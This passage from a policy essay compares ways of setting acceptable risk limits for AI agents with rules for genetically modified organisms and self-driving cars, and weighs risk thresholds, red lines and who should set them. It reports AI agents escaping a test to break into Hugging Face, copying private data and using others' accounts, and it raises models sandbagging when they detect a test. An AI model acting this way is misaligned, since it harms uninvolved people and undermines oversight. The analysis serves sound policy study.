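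Hugging Face could not have consented for everyone affected. One agent copied part of a customer's private dataset into a public one, and agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. Delangue's later thanks to OpenAI could not count as permission from the account holders, some of whom may have had no connection with AI research. The Philadelphia police might have agreed to receive test messages, but they could not have consented for a person accused by a false tip.

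Whoever accepts the risk of a test on behalf of people who can't be identified in advance should be independent of whoever wants the results. This applies to public bodies that run tests, since they have some of the same incentives as developers. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves access on as standard.

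### How biologists get permission

European law already separates these roles for genetically modified organisms. Directive 2009/41/EC covers work with modified microorganisms in closed facilities and divides it into four classes of risk. A laboratory needs written consent from a public authority before starting work in the two highest classes. If a leak could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must be in place before work starts. The laboratory must report any accident to the authority immediately.

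Researchers who want to grow a genetically modified crop in an open field face stricter conditions. Under Directive 2001/18/EC, they must give the authority a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. They may plant only after the authority has agreed in writing, and the public has a chance to comment. Neighbouring farmers cannot veto the trial, but the authority that decides does not profit from the crop.

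A hacking test with the safeguards off is like work in a closed laboratory, and a test on the live web is like a field trial. Under similar rules for AI, OpenAI would have needed approval for its test environment and had to report the escape in May. An outside official who didn't need the test results might then have stopped the test before the agents reached Hugging Face.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for testing some high-risk systems in real-world conditions. An authority must approve the plan, and participants must normally give informed consent. The rule protects people who knowingly take part in a test, but nobody at Hugging Face was taking part in OpenAI's test.

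The comparison is limited because officials can find the farms next to a field on a map, while an agent chooses which systems to access during the test. An AI regulator would therefore have to approve conditions instead of locations, such as how the developer must monitor its agents and how quickly it must warn anyone they affect. It also could not examine each run, since OpenAI's July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. The authorities may take 90 days to decide on a field trial, and in that time an AI developer may have replaced the model it wanted to test.

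### What realistic tests can justify

Developers argue that they must test dangerous abilities before release, because otherwise they would learn about them from attacks on the public. OpenAI runs its models without the usual safeguards to find out the most they can do and design protections to match. It adds that models with strong hacking abilities can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

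This is a strong argument for running the tests, but a much weaker defence of what happened at Hugging Face, because the test was never supposed to involve real companies. The break-in also spoiled the measurement, since agents looking for a way to cheat were not doing the task OpenAI wanted to score. OpenAI did learn how capable its agents were against real defences, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

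Test conditions can also be more dangerous than ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. Outsiders exposed to a test do not get the protection that this setup gives customers.

Testing on a realistic simulation can provide some of the benefits of a live test without putting outsiders at risk. If the UK institute had first tested Mythos 5 on a convincing copy of the internet, and each run had the same 9 in 43 chance of going wrong as on the real one, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. A model that recognised the copy might behave better, so a clean result would not prove the live test safe.

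The benefits of a test do not excuse a developer from taking further precautions. Suppose a test prevents $1 million of expected harm after release but has a 1% chance of doing $5 million of damage to an outsider. The expected damage is $50,000, so running the test is better than skipping it. If $20,000 of extra containment would cut the chance of damage to 0.1%, the expected damage would fall by $45,000, so the developer should pay for the containment too.

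Liability would encourage this only if outsiders claimed compensation, which they are unlikely to do if they do not know that an agent was involved or whose it was. A developer that is slow to tell them may therefore also avoid paying for the harm.

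## Automated vehicles, where the law names an acceptable level

A self-driving car is an AI system that acts on its own among people who never chose the risk. Unlike most AI agents, it has a public safety standard in Britain. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act settled the benchmark, but people still disagree about whether it is high enough and how to show that a car meets it.

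### The careful and competent driver

Under the Act, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified places and conditions with nobody watching the road. The Act defines "safely" as to "an acceptably safe standard". That definition alone would leave as much room for judgement as the EU's AI Act does, so the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles and get both Houses of Parliament to approve it. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

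The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft statement of ten principles, including that self-driving vehicles should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The draft sets the standard at that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way. It also wants to match a draft United Nations regulation, and it fears that a stricter standard would delay cars that could prevent crashes.

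The draft has no numerical limit. The department considered a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but British trials are too small to show in the near future whether a car meets one. Police collision records also vary in quality between areas, and crash figures are available only after a car is on the road. The department chose to test behaviour instead, assuming that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption may not hold in situations nobody thought to test. As a later check, the Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how the authorised vehicles have performed.

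### Who answers for the car

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. When nobody in the car is in a position to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

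If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the transport secretary can fine the company, order it to prevent a repeat, or make it compensate road users for loss, inconvenience or annoyance. The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Officials only have to show that a human driver would have committed an offence by doing the same thing; they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

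The person in the driver's seat generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. This protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or people who tamper with the car to use self-driving where it is not authorised. The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash of 2018 would not have been protected, because she was in a test car and was supposed to be watching the road.

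The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as air and rail accident investigators do. They can require companies and police forces to hand over evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators examined.

### Britain and the United States in late 2026

Most of this system is not yet in operation. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

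A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless passenger trials since 15 May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage by early September. When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, every car had a licensed driver who remained legally responsible for the journey.

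The government issues these permits, but for London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the authority should have the licensing power itself. The committee is not convinced that safety results from American cities will apply to London's roads. It also heard that driverless cars hesitate, make unexpected manoeuvres and interact badly with emergency services. A car that blocks an ambulance could cause a death that does not appear in any crash statistics.

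The United States has no single federal level of safety for driverless cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. But *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Ten crashes in a million miles would be a much worse record than ten in 100 million, but the two would look the same in the federal data.

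A 2025 amendment brought the threshold for reporting minor damage closer to the one for human drivers. The gap in mileage data remained in July 2026, when the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said the system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### The newest crash figures

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, voluntarily publishes its mileage. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

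| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types, including others | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |

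For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo raised its injury-crash figure for human drivers because people do not report about a third of these crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

An independent study for IIHS found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the company's crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (uncertainty range 60% to 75%).

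The results for particular cities and crash types are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly above the human rate in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, and the true figure could be anywhere from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

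Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. A crash is less likely to injure anyone when the car is empty, which is a benefit but does not come from better driving. Another limit raised by analysts is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived, questioned the companies' safety claims in evidence to the London committee. None of these results can show how safe another company's cars are.

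### How much safer people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risks of self-driving vehicles and others those of human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to find the risk tolerable. The risk from self-driving vehicles had to be about a hundredth of the existing traffic risk for half of the respondents to find it acceptable.

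Later research examined why people demand so much safety from automated vehicles. In three studies with more than 4,500 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people distrust algorithms and tend to consider themselves better-than-average drivers. Someone who believes they are safer than most drivers sees little benefit in a car that is only safer than the average driver.

In Britain, the Department for Transport held six public workshops and found moderate support for the "careful and competent" standard. Support was greater once participants understood that the standard was higher than that of average driving, though many found the phrase ambiguous. A survey by DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase support for automated vehicles.

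Whether Waymo already meets a requirement to be five times as safe as human drivers depends on which crashes count. Its injury crash rate is 82% lower than the human rate, which makes its cars between five and six times as safe. By IIHS's broader count of crashes that people would report to the police, they are only about three times as safe.

A demanding standard can also cause deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose human drivers kill 90 people a year on journeys that robotaxis could take over. Robotaxis three times as safe would kill 30, so waiting five years for ones five times as safe could mean 300 more deaths. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

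But the public's reaction to crashes also affects how many lives the technology can save. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. A government that authorises automated cars before the public will tolerate their mistakes may therefore lose the safety benefits.

### Average drivers or careful ones

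Before Parliament passed the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, consulted on whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents all wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low, while others doubted that the cars could meet it.

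Whether a car passes can depend on which drivers it is compared with. In a hypothetical city, people drive 100 million miles a year and have 400 crashes, an average of 4 per million miles. Drunk, distracted or reckless drivers cover 10 million of those miles and have 130 of the crashes. The other drivers have 270 crashes in 90 million miles, or 3 per million. A robotaxi with 3.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful ones.

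Nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted, so researchers can measure the crash rate of all drivers but can only estimate that of careful ones. The best crash data therefore compare automated vehicles with all drivers, an easier standard than the careful driver in British law. Streetsblog USA criticizes the easier standard in the headline of *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Waymo says it also tests its cars against a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, but it cannot turn that model into a comparable crash rate.

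### Fewer crashes or no new dangers

A lower crash total can hide a new kind of danger. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, probably making the injuries worse. A human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. But an IIHS researcher said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymos "have never run off the road into trees", as people sometimes do. He thought their crashes were less egregious as well as less frequent.

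*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This method does not require mileage data, so it can include companies that do not publish any, but it cannot show whether a type of crash has become more common. For example, front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and almost half of Waymo's, but Waymo has only about half as many of these collisions per mile.

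The distribution of harm matters too. Robotaxis that prevented 50 deaths a year among people in cars but caused 5 more among cyclists would make roads safer overall. They could still violate the British principle against a disproportionate increase in risk to one group.

Robotaxis could make roads more dangerous if they added enough traffic. At the crash rate IIHS measured, they would have to drive more than three miles for every mile of human driving they replaced. That is unlikely, but the total would include miles driven empty between passengers.

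### How many miles are enough?

Waymo has driven enough to show a clear difference in injury rates from average drivers in the places where it operates. Deaths are much rarer. In the IIHS study, human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a 33% chance of the same result.

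A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. Showing that it was five times as safe would take about 680 million miles. Any fatal crash would increase the miles needed.

The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same car in similar conditions. Waymo approves each software release separately, and a major update or a move to London, where the roads are different, could make the earlier miles less relevant. The draft British principles require human comparison data to come from comparable places and to be representative of unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding British drivers.

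### What would an AI agent need?

Regulators had four advantages with cars that they mostly lack with general-purpose agents. One is that exposure can be measured in miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of reported driverless incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant.

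An agent's work has no equally natural unit. Suppose an agent makes two serious errors in 1,000 jobs of ten actions each, or one error per 5,000 actions. If the developer splits each job into 20 smaller actions and the agent still makes two errors, the rate halves to one per 10,000, but customers are no better off. Counting jobs would avoid this problem for an agent that only buys groceries, but it would work poorly for one that both resets passwords and rewrites company databases.

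Automated cars can also be compared with human drivers, whom courts and driving examiners were judging long before cars could drive themselves. An agent that keeps accounts could similarly be required to match a careful and competent bookkeeper, even before anyone had measured how often bookkeepers make mistakes. The comparison is less useful when agents do things no employee could, as when hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

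Crash records are incomplete, but police and insurers learn of most serious crashes because someone is hurt or a vehicle is wrecked. Even so, the IIHS researchers had to narrow 1,692 company reports to 736 relevant crashes, and they judged only 159 of those serious enough to report to the police. An AI agent's failure may leave no visible damage. Anthropic's first search of its own test records missed a serious incident, and a deployer with fewer staff would probably miss more.

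The British Act makes one company answerable for how each car drives, which is reasonable because the authorisation specifies where and in what conditions the car may drive itself. That company does not face a penalty for a traffic offence if an operator's failure to follow the rules was the only cause.

Firms often split responsibility for an agent, and the deployer may connect the agent to new accounts after the sale. A developer could take responsibility for a repairs agent that only reads tenants' messages and books engineers, but it could not reasonably do the same if the letting agency later allowed the agent to move money or hire staff.

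## Proposals for common limits and for who should set them

Britain could use the careful driver as its standard for automated cars because courts already knew what careful driving looked like. General-purpose AI has no equivalent standard, and people who want common limits disagree about where to start. Some researchers would set a numerical limit on risk, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. Some campaigners would ban certain abilities outright. Others think we must first decide who has the right to set the limits.

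### Working backwards from a risk limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk limits with the capability thresholds that AI companies use. A risk limit might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. They consider a risk limit more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, but it is harder to apply because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. They recommend that a company set a risk limit, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. If estimates improve, companies could base decisions more directly on the risk limit.

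The calculation starts with a limit on harm and works back to a limit on the model's ability. In the water example, criminals attempt 20 attacks a year on public water supplies, 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI, and the limit on total risk is 0.05 successful attacks a year. Dividing 0.05 by 20 gives a maximum acceptable success rate of 0.25%. A model may therefore make attackers at most 2.5 times as likely to succeed as they are without AI.

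Testers would struggle to measure a success rate as low as 0.25%, since 400 simulated attacks would produce only one success on average. They could instead test each step of an attack separately. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker without AI has a 10% chance of completing each one after completing those before it, so the base rate is 0.1%. A model could raise the chance to about 13.6% at every step, or to 25% at only one step, before the overall rate reached 0.25%.

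The company could use these figures as capability thresholds and compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. It would need roughly 1,300 attempts in each group to have a good chance of telling 13.6% from 10%, but only about 100 to tell 25% from 10%. So the company could easily miss a model that gives a little help at every step, even though that model is as dangerous overall as one that gives a lot of help at a single step.

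The thresholds also depend on the figure of 20 attempts a year, which is hard to know:

| Attempts a year | Highest acceptable success rate | Compared with the base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 5 times |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2.5 times |
| 50 | 0.1% | No room for any increase |
| 100 | 0.05% | Over the limit even without AI |

Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance of 20 attempts a year and a 20% chance of 100. The average is 36, so the success rate must not exceed about 0.14%, or 1.4 times the base rate. A regulator who wanted to meet the limit even if there were 100 attempts could not approve a completely harmless model, because criminals would already exceed the limit without it. Anyone who sets a limit on total risk therefore has to say whether it applies to the average estimate or to a pessimistic one.

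### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage done. It then estimates how these figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in two hacking tests.

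Nine of the 43 security experts invited gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate that was a third of the risk without AI.

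Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. They could compare the models with human experts on the ransomware scenario, where the models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But the models' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the models'. A regulator who relied on the models might accept a system that the human experts would reject.

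The estimates suggest that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They published the figures so that experts could see where they disagree with one another. In the water example, two experts who reach opposite verdicts on a model might find that they agree about the success rate, but that one expects 20 attempts a year and the other 50. They could settle much of that difference by asking water companies for their incident records. If both had only called the risk "moderate", they would not have known to ask for those records.

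Many specialists share the doubts about estimation. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk limits hard to set and check (average 1.23). The average was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a limit should automatically block a system's release. They strongly supported examining a system that exceeded a limit more closely before release (1.49).

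These answers fit the cautious role that Koessler and colleagues propose for risk limits. They don't justify having no limit, because a company that releases a model without estimating its risk still accepts that risk on behalf of other people.

### False precision and Bayesian networks

Even a careful estimate can mislead people if they forget how uncertain it is. A figure such as 0.05 attacks a year looks as reliable as a crash rate based on millions of miles of driving. One remedy is to use broad bands instead of exact figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme that places each risk in one of ten categories, using six levels of severity and nine bands of likelihood.

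Bands make the uncertainty plain but can hide large differences. If one band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a model with a risk of 1 in 990 gets the same rating as one with a risk of 1 in 110, although the second risk is nine times as high. A developer could also make a model several times riskier without changing its rating.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that lead to an outcome, with probabilities attached to each factor and to the links between them. New evidence about one factor updates the probabilities of the others.

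Their main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails. Here is a small version with invented figures:

| | Crude email | Polished email |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the company's filter | 10% | 30% |
| Employee opens it if it arrives | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance that an employee opens it | 1% | 15% |

If 20% of the attackers' emails are polished, employees open 3.8% of all the emails sent. If AI raises the polished share to 80%, they open 12.2%. If the limit is 10%, the company could get back under it by improving its filter so that only 20% of polished emails get through, which would lower the overall rate to 8.2%.

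The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. Before AI raised the share of polished emails, 79% of the emails that employees opened were polished, although only 20% of the emails sent were. An investigator who saw only the opened emails would greatly overestimate how common polished ones were among those sent.

The network's main advantage over a fixed threshold is that it can include defences and change as evidence comes in. Murray and colleagues also used Bayesian networks, but did not model how defenders would respond to AI, which matters for phishing. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails produced automatically by AI, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. A threshold based only on the click rates would exaggerate the danger to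 a company that used such a detector.

New evidence could also reduce the uncertainty about the number of attempted attacks on water supplies. If water companies recorded 25 attempts in the first three months, the network would shift almost all the probability from 20 attempts a year to 100. The regulator would learn that the total risk was over the limit, probably before any attack had succeeded.

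Jackson and colleagues offer a method but do not propose a limit. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products, and that there is no standard way to turn a model's test scores into probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on which kind of risk model suits which kind of AI risk. Most current risk models treat their estimates as independent, although ten estimates form 45 pairs, any of which might be linked. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

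A network can therefore give a precise but wrong answer if someone left out a link. But others can inspect the diagram and find the missing link, which they could not do with an unexplained verdict that the risk is "acceptable". Even a perfect network would not show where to set the limit, which Jackson and colleagues call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

### Banning particular abilities

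Supporters of red lines would avoid much of this calculation. Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a limit that rules out an ability whatever safeguards the developer adds. Precedents include treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines instead of setting an acceptable number. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories from around the world, asks for clear, verifiable limits on risks that everyone would find unacceptable.

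In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, agreed on five red lines. Each still leaves something to decide:

| No AI system should | What an inspector would need to know |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether approving a research project also approves every improvement the AI makes during it |
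| Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | How much is "unduly" |
| Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is "substantial", and compared with which baseline |
| Be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | How large a loss is "serious" |
| Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

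The Hugging Face break-in shows why the wording matters. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to, so a regulator could argue that they had the forbidden hacking ability. OpenAI could reply that the losses were not serious. The two would then be arguing about how much harm was done, which is the kind of argument a ban was meant to avoid.

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a company should pause development and release if a system crosses a red line (1.27). The survey asked about red lines in general, so there is much less evidence of support for particular ones. Three of the 45 participants in an accompanying public consultation named self-replication as a possible red line.

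Of all the statements, the experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). But even an independent tester can't prove that a system lacks an ability. If a model gets 300 chances to copy itself in testing and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 such chances in use would produce about 100 copies.

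A model might also fail on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested. So a government that bans an ability still has to decide how many tests showing no sign of it are enough, and accept some risk of being wrong.

### Wrongs that don't fit on a scale

Bans have a stronger justification where rights are involved. An employer whose agent rejected every applicant in a wheelchair would wrong those applicants even if the agent also found better candidates for every job. A rule that allowed such rejections for up to 1 applicant in 1,000 would look like permission to discriminate. The EU's AI Act takes this approach by prohibiting certain practices outright.

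But even if an employer obeys the ban, its agent may occasionally reject someone because of a disability without anyone intending it. Human recruiters do the same, and nobody can promise that it will never happen. The ban restricts what the employer may set out to do, and a limit on the error rate determines how much effort the employer must put into preventing mistakes. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects should be able to claim compensation even if the error rate is within the limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends a similar combination of firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable in any circumstances and probability estimates for other risks.

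Numerical limits work less well for harms that people cannot compare. An agent that causes ten data leaks and one wrongful arrest is not obviously better or worse than one that causes a hundred leaks and no arrests. The experts surveyed wanted separate risk limits for different kinds of harm (1.22) and opposed a single limit for everything (−0.67). With separate limits, nobody has to decide how many leaks are as bad as an arrest, although a regulator with a small budget would still have to choose which to investigate first.

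### Would governments agree?

Governments have different reasons to build AI and different fears about it, so they may never agree on one figure. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on identifying the point at which AI risks become severe. According to Jackson and colleagues, nobody had published an authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepted by January 2026.

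This objection is strongest for models that anyone can download. Suppose one country sets a limit of 0.05 successful attacks a year on its water supplies and its neighbour sets a limit of 0.1. If a company in the second country releases a downloadable model that meets only the looser limit, criminals can use it against either country. The stricter country cannot enforce its limit alone, and its developers will complain that they have lost business without making anyone safer.

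A ban may be easier to agree on than a numerical risk limit. Two rival governments can both want to keep AI from helping terrorists build a biological weapon, even if they disagree about most other things. Each would still need to know that the other was complying, and neither would readily let foreign inspectors examine its most advanced models. The scientists who agreed on the five red lines could not commit their governments to inspections.

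However, many limits don't need a treaty. A country can set its own limit for agents that book gas repairs, because the people at risk live there and the letting agencies that use the agents must obey its laws. Failing to agree on catastrophic risks is therefore a poor reason to leave ordinary agents without a limit.

### Who should choose the figure?

Schuett and colleagues also asked who should set the thresholds:

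| Who should set them | Average score, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts rejected today's usual arrangement, in which companies choose their own limits. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect the choice (1.54). The answers are less representative than the number of participants might suggest, because most of those invited belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and almost a third of those who gave their location lived in the United States. The survey also had questions about what thresholds should be like, but none about whether they were a good idea.

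Participants from the private sector differed from the others on some questions. On average they were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk limits (−0.08), while everyone else mildly supported it (0.70). They were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33). The companies that would have to do the backward calculation may therefore need more persuading than the academics who recommend it.

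Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk limits. Their view is compatible with using a panel if the panel advises and the regulator decides. A regulator that ignored the panel's advice would have to explain why, and voters could blame the government that appointed the regulator. If the panel decided, nobody in particular would be accountable for a bad limit.

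The panel would also need a rule for combining its members' views. Suppose nine members propose limits on successful water attacks of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 a year. The average is about 0.07 and the middle proposal is 0.05. If the most lenient member proposes 2 instead of 0.2, the average rises to 0.27 but the middle proposal stays at 0.05. Taking the middle proposal prevents one member from raising the limit with an extreme figure, but it does not help if the industry has filled most of the seats.

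Experts wanted a panel to hear from academics (1.43), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04), but gave less weight to the general public (0.66). Some doubted that members of the public know enough to contribute. That is a good reason to leave the estimate of 0.05 attacks a year to specialists, but the people who drink the water can still help decide whether that rate is low enough.

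The experts agreed more about the form a limit should take. They supported an upper bound above which risks are unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which companies need do nothing more (0.91). Between the two, they wanted companies to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). British safety regulators have used essentially this scheme for decades. But the experts were neutral about working out acceptable levels from the risks people take in everyday life (−0.02), as Starr did in 1969.

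### What opinion polls can contribute

Opinion polls can help show whether the public wants more caution. Pollsters might ask whether AI is developing too fast, or how concerned people are that it could threaten human survival. If most people said AI was developing too fast and that they were concerned, many of them would probably think companies and governments were accepting too much risk.

A regulator could not turn such answers into a limit, because "too fast" has no unit and does not specify the right speed. Two people may both be "somewhat concerned" when one puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 and the other puts it at 1 in 100,000 but thinks even that is too high. Someone may also want AI development in general to slow down but want a new AI-designed medicine as soon as possible.

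Pollsters trying to help set a limit would describe one use of AI, its benefits and the people at risk, and then ask about specific numerical levels of risk. People may find counts of deaths easier to judge than small probabilities. In a country of 300 million people, an annual risk of death of 1 in 1 million for each person means about 300 deaths a year, and 1 in 10 million means about 30. Pollsters could ask half the sample about deaths and the other half about probabilities to measure how much the wording affects the answers.

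The regulator would still have to decide what to do with the results. If half of the respondents would accept 30 deaths a year and the other half only 10, a limit of 30 would expose the second group to a risk they had refused, while a limit of 10 might deny the first group a service they wanted. The regulator would have to give both groups its reasons and tell them how to challenge the decision.
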